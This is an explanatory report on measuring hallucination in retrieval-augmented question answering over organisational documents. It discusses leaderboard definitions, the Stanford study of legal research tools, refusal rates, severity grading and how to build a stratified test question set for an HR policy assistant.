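# Measuring hallucination in question answering over private documents: benchmark design and the limits of a zero-hallucination target

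## Background: answering questions from private documents

Many organisations use AI to answer questions from private documents, such as staff policies, equipment manuals and case records. The AI is a language model, a program that has learned to write plausible text from a very large amount of existing text, and it has no access to those documents on its own. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages in the organisation's collection and the language model writes an answer from them. The answer sometimes contains a statement that the documents do not support, commonly called a hallucination. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to decide what to count, which questions to ask, who grades the answers and how far to trust the resulting figure.

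### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, typically a few hundred words long, because the one sentence that matters would be hard to find if a search returned whole documents. The software then builds an index of the passages. The simplest kind lists which words occur where. Many systems also use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a second model produces from the passages. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The fixed, dated collection of documents that was indexed is called the corpus.

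When a question arrives, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and picks the few passages whose numbers are closest. It sends these to the language model with the question and some instructions, such as to use only these passages and to cite each one. The model then writes the reply. Google Cloud describes the standard business set-up as one search of the private database, which returns a few relevant documents and leads to one answer.

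Giving a language model documents to consult helps it in the way that an open-book exam is easier than a closed-book one, a comparison that *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) uses for legal research products. A model asked for the year of an obscure court case may produce a realistic but wrong year if it has no documents, whereas it only has to copy the date if it is given the database entry. Citations are a weaker safeguard than they look, because in many systems the model writes the citation along with the sentence and can attach a genuine document number to a claim that the document does not contain.

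An employer might have 400 staff-policy documents and an assistant of this kind, and staff might ask it a million questions a year, or about 2,700 a day. One employee asks how many days of unused leave carry over into next year. The current policy, dated January 2026, allows five days, but a later paragraph lets anyone returning from parental leave carry over everything. A copy of the 2023 version, which allowed ten days, is still in the folder.

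### Where an unsupported claim gets in

The search can fail to find the relevant passage. For example, an employee writes "roll over my holiday" where the policy has "carry-forward of annual entitlement", and the closest matches are about holiday pay. The model should then give a refusal, a reply that the documents found do not answer the question, but models do not reliably do so. Magesh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which distracting passages, which resemble the question without answering it, made answers worse.

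The search may instead find the outdated 2023 policy. The assistant then replies "ten days" and cites a real document that gives that number. This case is awkward to evaluate because the answer is faithful to its source but wrong for the employee. Magesh and colleagues show the same failure in a commercial legal research tool, which applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Searching by similarity of wording does little to prevent this, since an old version and its replacement are usually nearly identical. They have to be separated another way, such as by filtering by date or removing old versions from the folder.

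Even when the model receives the right passage, it can misread it. It may apply the five-day limit to someone just back from parental leave, or extend the parental-leave exception to everyone. Sometimes the error comes from how the document was split into passages. If the exception is in a different passage from the rule, the model may never have received it.

The last route is what the model learned in training. Many employers require carried-over days to be used by 31 March, so the model adds that rule when asked about carry-over, although this employer has no such rule. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) attributes retrieval's failure to fully eliminate hallucination to this tendency to add unsupported details. The tendency is probably strongest where the organisation departs from common practice. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may have seen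 far more text about a general rule than about the special case in front of it, and may follow the general rule. Prem AI, a vendor, gives a business example in which an assistant recommends the industry-standard period for keeping data to a company whose regulator requires a different one.

All of these failures look the same to the employee, who sees a fluent sentence followed by a reference. The difference matters to a tester because many published tests give the model the correct, current passage, which rules out the first two failures.

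### The demand for zero

The manager responsible for the assistant asks for "zero hallucinations", which is an understandable goal. An employee who is told ten days, plans around them and gets five has a grievance, and the employer has put the wrong figure in writing. At this volume, even low rates produce many hallucinated answers. One in a hundred is 10,000 a year, and one in a thousand is 1,000.

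Vendors have encouraged the wish for zero hallucinations. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's legal research product, and other legal research marketing promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims and found them overstated. Vendors well outside law have since made similar promises. The market intelligence firm IMN announced over 99% factual consistency and a platform virtually free of hallucinations, according to BriefGlance's *IMN Claims 99% AI Accuracy, Tackling Costly 'Hallucination' Crisis* (2026). If that 99% applied to whole answers, there could still be up to 10,000 bad ones a year at the employer's volume. Cognetryx, which sells document assistants to regulated businesses, presents zero hallucination as a property of its architecture, arguing that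 the system ties every answer to a verifiable source. Such a rule can guarantee that an answer includes a link, but somebody still has to check that the linked page supports what the answer says.

Some marketing that promises zero hallucination turns out to claim less. Ijaz (2026), writing about "hallucination-free" chatbots for customer support, concedes early on that "hallucination-resistant" is more accurate. A system can also reach zero simply by refusing every question. The manager presumably does not want that, so any hallucination rate should be reported with a refusal rate.

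### What the public leaderboards measure

A manager looking for an independent hallucination rate will find several that differ widely. Three of the best-known sources each measure something different.

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that compares models on hallucination in summaries. Each model is given an article and told to summarise it using nothing else, and Vectara's own commercial detection model labels the summary as hallucinated or not. The current set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

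FACTS Grounding, from Google, comes closer to question answering. A model receives a document and a request to answer a question about it, summarize it or rewrite it. The longest documents are about 20,000 words, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. The test has 1,719 examples, and automated judges first decide whether each response meets the request and then whether the document supports it (Google DeepMind, 2024). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which keeps the task and improves the judges.

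*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) involves no documents. It originally used 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test what models know unaided and whether they decline to answer when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains the benchmark, and in October 2026 it dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The current results are in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

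| Leaderboard | What the headline figure is | Maintainer's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, from Vectara | Hallucinated summaries as a share of the summaries the model wrote; refusals do not count | At the launch of the current set, late 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 3.3% (lowest), Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |
| FACTS Grounding v2, from Cheng and colleagues | Responses that pass, as a share of all responses | December 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2% (highest), GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% |
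| AA-Omniscience v1.1, from Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | Late 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon 4% (lowest) |

The figures in the first two rows are about a year old, and the models in them have successors. Gemini 3 Pro appears in both rows. It hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and failed on 31% of the FACTS tasks. Part of the difference must come from the scoring, since FACTS also fails responses that do not do what the user asked, so the 31% is not a hallucination rate. The documents, tasks and judges differ too. Even within Vectara's leaderboard, the rate rises with the length and complexity of the article, and it is higher for a technical reference manual than for a news story. The rate for 400 staff policies is unknown.

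The 4% in the last row is the figure most likely to mislead, because it leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly, declines 384 and gets 16 wrong. Its rate by this definition is 16 out of 400, or 4%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 1.6% of the questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the result as the model hallucinating "4.2% of the time", which is a different quantity.

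The definition can also distort in the other direction. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, with 79% of questions right, and a net score of 67. A net score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, the model answered about 12% of questions wrong. Its "hallucination rate" is then roughly 57%, because the rate divides that 12% by the 21% of questions it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model to judge by its name, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, most likely because it declines many questions. The measure is still useful for showing how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, but it cannot predict how many of a million answers will be wrong.

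For the policy assistant, the larger problem is that none of the three tests measures retrieval. The first two supply the text, so a search cannot miss it or return a superseded version, and the third has no text to find. The wider FACTS suite does include a test with web search, but Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that every model there gets the same search tool so that differences in retrieval do not affect the comparison. That is sensible for ranking models, but the employer is buying the retrieval system along with the model, and the retrieval settings and the state of the document folder may well matter more than the choice between two leading models. A leaderboard can help the employer draw up a shortlist, but finding this assistant's hallucination rate requires testing the assistant itself on the employer's documents with its employees' questions.

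### A measured rate is an estimate

Nobody can check a million answers by hand, so the test will use a sample. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 questions at random from the year's log, checks the answers and finds ten that contain an unsupported claim. The measured rate is 2%. Another 500 questions might easily have produced seven or thirteen such answers, even with the same assistant and documents. The 2% is therefore an estimate of the true rate over all the questions. Estimates from larger samples vary less, which is one reason Vectara went from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700.

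A confidence interval estimates how much that luck could affect a score. Cheng and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro's grounding score as 74.2 plus or minus 2.0, which is a 95% confidence interval from 72.2 to 76.2. Intervals computed this way contain the true score in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.6 and 69.0 with margins of 2.1 each, could easily change places on a new set of documents. Claude 4.5 Opus has a wider margin, 3.3, probably because the testers scored it on fewer examples. The margin covers only the luck of sampling, and it applies even when every answer in the sample passes. If the test questions are unlike the ones staff ask, or the grader overlooks unsupported claims, the score will be wrong but the interval will be just as narrow.

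## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

The evaluator who found ten bad answers in 500 must already have decided what makes an answer bad. With a stricter rule, the evaluator might have counted twenty of the same answers as bad, and with a looser one, four. Researchers who study hallucination do not agree on what the word means, yet people tend to leave their rule unwritten because the meaning seems clear. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of those papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere in the literature, the word covers unfaithful summaries, faulty reasoning and answers in which the model admits that it is unsure.

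### Unsupported, contradicted or false

Suppose an employee who has not been on parental leave asks how many days of unused leave carry over. The assistant replies, "Five days. Many other employers set a limit too." The current policy supports the first sentence. The second is true, but nothing in the 400 documents supports it. An evaluator who counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination would flag this answer, while one who counts only false claims, or only claims that the documents contradict, would pass it.

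Small changes to the reply move the labels again:

| Reply | Unsupported by the current policy | Contradicted by it | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five days." | No | No | No |
| "Five days. Many other employers set a limit too." | Yes | No | No |
| "Five days, which you must use by 31 March." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Ten days." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Five days. Call extension 4410 to book them." (The number is in the policy but has since changed.) | No | No | Yes |

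The third row is the main argument against counting only contradictions. The policy sets no deadline for using the days, so the invented deadline doesn't contradict it, but this is the kind of error the manager is worried about. The last row shows the problem with using truth as the standard. The assistant did what the employer asked, and whoever maintains the policy is at fault. A grader would also have to call the extension to check whether the answer was true.

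For an assistant that is supposed to answer only from the documents, "unsupported" is the natural standard. It matches the manager's request, and a grader needs only the documents to apply it. However, harmless unsupported remarks also count as hallucinations under this standard. An evaluator can help distinguish them from more serious errors by also recording whether each unsupported claim is contradicted or false, which takes little extra work once the claim has been found.

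The evaluator also has to specify which documents can support an answer. If the search returned only the outdated 2023 policy, "ten days" is faithful to everything the model received. That answer might reasonably pass a test of the model alone, but it should fail a test of the whole assistant. For the latter, the list of designated documents should contain only current policies, even while the old copy is still in the searched folder.

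*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much the measured hallucination rate can depend on the definition used. Seven language models graded the same 900 answers under different definitions. Three small models had each answered the same 300 general-knowledge questions, which came with short reference answers such as "Paris". Under one definition, the judges were told to flag any claim that the reference did not support. Under another, they were told to flag an answer only if it contradicted the reference or itself, or contained a specific false detail. "Paris, founded in 1887" should be flagged under both, while a correct answer with a true extra detail should be flagged only under the first.

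A human annotator labelled 45% of the 900 answers as hallucinated under the factual standard. By the study's error counts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the same answers under the "unsupported" instruction and 48% under the factual one. In a separate experiment with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, making the instructions longer or more structured had no detectable effect, which confirmed that the change of definition was responsible. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers, the share of factually correct answers flagged under the "unsupported" instruction fell from 53% to 23%.

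Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, flagged 49% of the answers under the "unsupported" instruction and 44% under the factual one. Two strong models given the same strict definition must therefore have disagreed on at least 37% of the answers. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the reason. A one-sentence definition evidently leaves the judge a lot of room for interpretation, so an evaluator should add worked examples.

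The gap would probably be smaller for the policy assistant, because a whole policy supports far more statements than a one-word reference does. Valjakka and colleagues also note that the "unsupported" standard is often the right one for RAG. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but accidentally measure support.

### Cases that need a ruling in advance

Careful graders will disagree about some answers even after they have agreed on a standard. For example, "Five days, which is a full working week" contains an inference that holds for full-time staff, but for someone who works three days a week, five days is nearly two weeks of work. One workable rule is to accept whatever follows from the documents by arithmetic or the ordinary meaning of words, and to reject anything that needs a further fact about the employee or the organisation. Under this rule, the working-week remark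 fails unless the policy defines a working week.

The assistant may also give the right answer with the wrong citation, such as "five days" with a link to the travel policy. Magesh and colleagues count this as a hallucination in their study of legal research tools. Their example is a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Counting this as a hallucination also fits the "unsupported" standard, because citing a document for a sentence implies that the document supports it.

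Vendors have sometimes used a narrower definition. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its assistant, Lexis+ AI, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave them a real case that another judge had decided.

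Omissions are harder to classify. If an employee asks about carry-over and mentions having just returned from parental leave, "five days" is wrong, because the policy lets that person carry over everything. If the employee mentions nothing, the same reply is supported but leaves out an exception that might apply. Magesh and colleagues treat a partial answer as correct, but they coded a Lexis+ AI reply as hallucinated when it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and left out that the court in the cited case had struck the law down. The two decisions are compatible if an omission counts as a hallucination only when it reverses the answer for the person who asked. Other omissions should be counted separately, since a grader who checks only the claims in a reply will miss them.

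Two current policies can also conflict. For example, the leave policy might allow five days and the flexible-working policy eight. Each figure is supported by one document and contradicted by the other. If the employer has an order of precedence, graders should apply it. If it has none, the only good reply gives both figures and points out the conflict. Dropping such questions from the test would make the assistant look better than it is, because staff will still ask them.

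The last case is a false denial that looks like a refusal. "The policy makes no exception for parental leave" is a false claim about the policy, whereas "I could not find a rule about this" makes no claim about leave. Magesh and colleagues coded a false denial as a hallucination when Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool said that a court decision did not mention an earlier case on which the court had expressly relied.

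### Claims, answers and conversations

Suppose graders split every answer into separate claims and find that 0.2% of the claims are unsupported, which seems close to the manager's target. If a typical answer contains eight claims, and the claims fail independently, the chance that all eight are supported is 0.998⁸, or about 98.4%. About 1.6% of answers then contain at least one unsupported claim, which is 16,000 answers a year at a million questions a year. In general, a claim-level rate *p* and *n* independent claims give an answer-level rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A conversation with five such answers has 40 claims and about a 7.7% chance of containing at least one that is unsupported.

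Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. If 0.2% of claims are unsupported, a thousand answers with eight claims each would contain 16 unsupported claims on average. If each falls in a different answer, 1.6% of answers contain an unsupported claim. If they fill two answers completely, only 0.2% do. Errors in RAG probably do cluster, because a search that returns the wrong policy can spoil every sentence that follows. The true figure therefore probably lies between the two, and the evaluator has to count bad answers directly instead of converting from a claim rate.

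The same arithmetic applies to vendors' figures. IMN announced 99% factual consistency. If that figure is measured per claim and each answer makes eight independent claims, nearly 8% of answers would contain an error.

Another weakness of claim-level rates is that padding improves them. Suppose ten of 500 answers contain one unsupported claim each. With four claims per answer, the claim-level rate is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. If the assistant adds four safe sentences to each answer, such as a restatement of the question, the rate halves to 0.25%, but the same ten employees are misinformed. Graders may also split sentences differently, counting "Up to five days of annual leave carry over into next year" as one claim or three.

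For the policy assistant, the whole answer is the best unit for the headline rate. The employer logs questions, so it can convert a rate per question into a number of hallucinated answers per year. Recording individual claims is still useful because it helps the grader and the developer locate the fault. Conversations are a better unit where staff ask many follow-up questions, because an early mistake can affect every later reply and the employer may care more about how many people are misled than about how many replies are wrong.

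### The Stanford-led test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues had to settle all of this before testing the claims of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They collected 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Forty came word for word from existing collections, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

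The researchers preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, filing the questions before running the test so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. They had tried one question beforehand and reworded a few during the test, but excluding the reworded ones did not substantially change the rates.

The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and on Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from 23 to 27 May. For comparison, they ran the same questions on GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

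They graded each response for correctness first. A response with any false information was incorrect, and one that gave no answer or an irrelevant one was a refusal. They then graded the correct responses for groundedness, meaning how the response relates to its sources. A correct response was grounded if its key statements had valid citations, misgrounded if a cited source did not support the statement, and ungrounded if it had no citations for them. These labels combine into three outcomes:

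- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.

"Hallucinated" here therefore includes claims that are false in the real world, a different standard from the one suggested for the policy assistant. The researchers also defined a valid source more strictly than is usual in computer science. They counted a faithful account of a document from the wrong jurisdiction as misgrounded, even if the search had found nothing else.

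Three people graded the responses by hand. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded a random 48 and chose the same outcome for 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. That is substantial agreement for difficult legal material, but the graders still differed on about one response in seven, so the labels are too inconsistent to support a claim about one answer in a thousand.

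| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without the incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is the hallucinated share divided by the sum of the accurate and hallucinated shares. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval did help.

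Part of the difference in hallucination rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw comes from counting whole answers rather than individual statements. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and Magesh and colleagues note that a longer answer has more statements that could be false. If errors were spread evenly and independently over the words, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17% to about 26%. By this rough calculation, length accounts for about half of the gap.

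The causes differed as well. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the tool had found relevant sources. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and inapplicable sources contributed to 38%; some had both causes. Checking each answer only against the passages the tool had retrieved would probably have missed many of Lexis+ AI's errors.

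Both vendors objected. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis said its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" and mentioned a new version from late April, which the study had not covered. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. After the Westlaw results came out, Mike Dahn, who runs the product, wrote for Thomson Reuters that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of question that the company rarely or never sees.

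This is a fair objection, and Magesh and colleagues largely concede it. They deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The 90% and the 42% could both be right, and they might measure different things, because Dahn's reply does not define accuracy. Even so, 90% accuracy leaves one answer in ten inaccurate, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) points out that Dahn himself had made the "nearly zero" claim.

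The figures are now more than two years old, and the products have changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions and found the AI tools more accurate than lawyers, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Researchers still quote the 2024 figures because no newer study directly replaces them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites the rate of about one in six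 and adds that general fact-checking criteria do not always suit legal answers.

### Refusals and the denominator

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally reliable over all 202 questions, with a hallucination rate of 17% each. Among responses that gave a direct answer, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Its overall rate was no higher mostly because it often didn't answer. LexisNexis (2024) quoted the second comparison, which favors its product, in its marketing.

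Ask Practical Law AI searches only Thomson Reuters' practical guides. In the company's *AI on Trial*, product manager Emily Colbert explains that the company designed the tool to refuse questions the guides do not cover, including many in the study. By that account, much of the 62% is good behaviour, but this does not explain why nearly half of the remaining responses were hallucinated.

The same thing can happen when the policy assistant's settings change. Suppose it refuses 90 of 500 test questions and hallucinates on 10 of the 410 it answers, which is 2% of all questions and 2.4% of answers. The developer then makes it more cautious, and it refuses 290 questions and hallucinates on 5 of the other 210. Refusing 200 more questions has halved the rate over all questions to 1%, but the rate among answers is still 2.4%, so an employee who gets an answer is no safer than before.

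The hallucination rate over all questions makes the better headline figure, because a manager can use it to estimate how many hallucinated answers to expect in a year. An employee deciding how far to trust a reply needs the rate among answers given. Readers can calculate both rates if the evaluator publishes the number of questions, refusals and hallucinated answers.

It also helps to separate correct refusals from unhelpful ones. If the corpus does not contain the answers to 40 of the 500 questions, the assistant should refuse those 40, and every other refusal is a failure to help. Magesh and colleagues did something similar for their false-premise questions, marking a refusal as correct if the tool reported that it had found no relevant sources.

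Kim and colleagues want to keep hedged answers out of the hallucination count, because they think "I am not sure, but maybe ten days" warns the reader to check. They surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be separate, although only four had separated them in their own work. Reporting hedged answers separately is sensible, but leaving them out of the count is risky for a policy assistant. The employee still gets the wrong number, and an assistant that hedged every sentence would record no hallucinations. The safer rule is to count any unsupported claim, hedged or not, and mark the hedged ones. This rule also covers a reply that begins as a refusal and then guesses, such as "The policy has no deadline, but you normally have to use the days by 31 March."

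### Severity

A yes-or-no label treats the remark about other employers and the promise of ten days as equal failures. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their labels. The usual remedy is to sort hallucinated answers into a few levels by what would happen if the employee acted on them without checking. For the policy assistant, the lowest level could hold remarks that change nobody's decision. The invented deadline of 31 March would go in a middle level, since it might push someone into taking leave at a bad time. The top level would hold answers that cause someone to lose money, leave or a legal right, or that put the employer in breach of its obligations.

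Suppose six of the ten hallucinated answers in 500 fall in the lowest class, three in the middle and one at the top. The overall rate is still 2%, and the rate for the top class is 0.2%, or about 2,000 answers a year. The top-class rate is more useful to a manager, who can set a separate limit for it, although one case in 500 is weak evidence. The evaluator should define the classes before anyone sees the answers, because a disappointing result makes it tempting to reclassify some errors as minor. Lower classes should stay in the overall count for the same reason.

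It also matters how easily the employee could catch the mistake. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation attached to a wrong statement may be more dangerous than an invented case, because it is subtler and takes longer to uncover. An employee who is told "ten days" with no source might look up the policy. If the answer links to the 2023 version, an employee who checks will find ten days there, so that answer belongs in the higher class.

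## Building a question set from the organisation's documents

The same assistant can have a low or a high hallucination rate depending on the questions it is asked. Astrino (2025), in *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA*, ran one document assistant on two public question sets and had a language model check 500 answers from each. The assistant hallucinated on 0.8% of the questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set whose Wikipedia passages always contain the answer, and on 6.2% of those from MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Bing. (A success rate in the same results implies 3.2% for MS MARCO, still four times the SQuAD rate.) The documents differed too, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. But the assistant's search found a relevant passage for 97% of the SQuAD questions and only 62% of the MS MARCO ones.

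To measure a hallucination rate that applies to the questions staff ask, the evaluator freezes the document set, describes those questions and divides them into groups before choosing any test questions. The evaluator then has one expert write the answer keys and a second check them, and decides which questions to withhold from the developers.

### The documents and the question population

The evaluator starts by copying everything the assistant searches and recording the date, because a policy that changes halfway through the test can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The copy should include the leftover 2023 leave policy, since the live assistant can find it, even though it is not on the list of designated documents. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) also recorded hashes of the questions and corpus for *MARO*, a test of question answering over 245 Korean policy reports. A hash is a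 short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone edits the file, so the evaluator can show later that the files have not changed.

The question population is all the questions to which the measured rate should apply, weighted by how often staff ask them. For the policy assistant, this might be "every question typed into the assistant from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, including follow-ups, but not greetings or requests to draft text". The period covers a full year because some topics are seasonal. For example, questions about carrying over leave probably peak in December. *EvidenT* (2026) takes its evaluation questions from a month-long pilot of an enterprise assistant. These are real questions, but a single month can miss a seasonal topic.

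Leaving out questions that have no clear answer makes a question set less representative of what people ask. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) asked students at a Warsaw university faculty what they had recently needed to know, and collected 322 questions for a chatbot that answers from the faculty's web pages and documents. They could not match 49% of the questions to a page. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Dropping these questions would also remove most of the cases where the assistant ought to refuse.

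### Six types of question

A plain random sample contains mostly easy questions, so the evaluator divides the population of questions into strata, which are sampled and reported separately. Strata can be based on department, topic or difficulty. *Overcoming the "Impracticality" of RAG* (2026) suggests features of difficulty, such as whether the evidence is spread over several documents and how much its wording differs from the question's, and applies them to enterprise documents such as financial reports and manuals. The most useful strata for measuring hallucination group questions by the mistake they are likely to cause.

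| Type | Example | Supported reply | Likely hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | "What is the mileage rate for my own car?" | The rate in the travel policy | A common rate learned in training |
| Rule with an exception | "I'm just back from parental leave. How much unused leave can I carry over?" | All of it | Five days |
| Several documents | "Can I work from Spain for two weeks and claim the flight?" | Combines the remote-working and travel policies | One half found, the other guessed |
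| Superseded version | "How many days of leave carry over?" | Five days | Ten days, from the 2023 policy |
| False premise | "Which form do I need to carry over my ten days?" | The limit is five days | A form for ten days |
| Unanswerable | "By what date do I have to use the days I carried over?" | The policies give no date | 31 March |

Single-fact questions test the assistant on an easy task. Questions that span several documents are harder because the search has to find the right passage in each one. Khoeurn and colleagues asked what share of a province's vehicles were trucks and what share of its on-road fine-particle emissions came from trucks. The answers, 18.3% and 77.0%, were in different reports. They ran their system on the question three times, and it scored full marks for correctness in one run and zero in another.

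A superseded-version question needs two versions of a document that differ on something a grader can check. The evaluator can find these by listing every policy with an older copy in the folder and comparing the two. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead uses invented policies, with four dated versions for each of 60 topics, so every question about the current value has three outdated alternatives.

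A false-premise question should sound like an honest mistake. Such questions may be easier for models than they look. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a corpus of Wikipedia articles. It responded acceptably to 81% of the false-premise questions but only 17% of the underspecified ones, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no place given. Staff also write underspecified questions, such as "How much notice do I have to give?", which could be about resigning or booking a holiday. Underspecified questions can occur in any stratum, and the answer key should accept either a request to clarify or a reply that covers both meanings.

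Some questions, such as "How many days of leave carry over?", fit two types, in this case because an outdated document gives a different answer and the current rule has an exception. The evaluator needs a fixed rule for choosing between types, such as assigning each question to the rarest type it fits, so that two people sorting the same log get the same share of each type.

### Strata for the policy assistant

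An expert has to consult the documents to tell which stratum a question belongs to. So the evaluator draws 2,500 questions at random from the year's log and asks an HR specialist to sort them, which takes about 42 hours at a minute each. The evaluator calculates each stratum's share of traffic from the sorted sample, then draws test questions within each stratum. The shares below are illustrative.

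| Stratum | Share of traffic | Questions a year | Proportional sample of 500 | Held-back test | For developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 55% | 550,000 | 275 | 150 | 60 |
| Rule with an exception | 18% | 180,000 | 90 | 90 | 36 |
| Several documents | 9% | 90,000 | 45 | 70 | 28 |
| Superseded version | 7% | 70,000 | 35 | 70 | 28 |
| False premise | 3% | 30,000 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Unanswerable | 8% | 80,000 | 40 | 70 | 28 |
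| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | 500 | 500 | 200 |

If the assistant hallucinates on one in five false-premise questions, it gives 6,000 hallucinated answers a year. A proportional sample would contain only about three of them, while the held-back test would contain about ten, enough for a developer to look for a pattern. Because the test no longer has the same mix of questions as the traffic, the evaluator has to weight the strata by their real shares before reporting an overall rate. A log of 2,500 questions is just large enough for this plan, since 3% of it is 75 false-premise questions and the two sets need 70.

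Real questions also cluster on a few documents. In Kucia and Gawlik's data, the academic calendar was the right page for 25% of the student questions that had one, and the top three pages covered 44%. A program that always returned the five most popular pages would have done as well as the best search system they tested. A search system can therefore score well overall while barely working outside the popular pages, which is another reason to check the score for each stratum.

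### Logs, experts and generated questions

Logs are the best source for the headline rate because they show how often staff ask something and how they phrase it. However, they contain few rare questions, and a rare question about redundancy pay may matter more than a thousand about mileage. Logs are also affected by the quality of the tool that recorded them, since staff who got a useless answer about pensions may have stopped asking about them. Before launch there is no log, and the nearest substitutes are the HR inbox, helpdesk tickets, intranet searches or a survey like the one in Warsaw. With all of these sources, someone has to remove names and medical details before the questions reach the test team.

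Subject experts are better at writing rare and difficult questions because they know where the exceptions are, but they tend to write too many of them and to use the official terms. In *EKRAG*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined expert writers with real user questions. They took about 200 questions that finance analysts had asked an early company chatbot and sorted them into types. Fourteen annotators with business and finance backgrounds then read company documents and wrote questions of those types. The types reflect what analysts actually asked, but the wording comes from people who had just read the answer.

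Experts may be more useful for writing answers than questions. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) pairs 200 questions that customers sent to the website builder Wix with answers that support specialists wrote from its help articles. This keeps the customers' own wording and still produces a reliable answer key.

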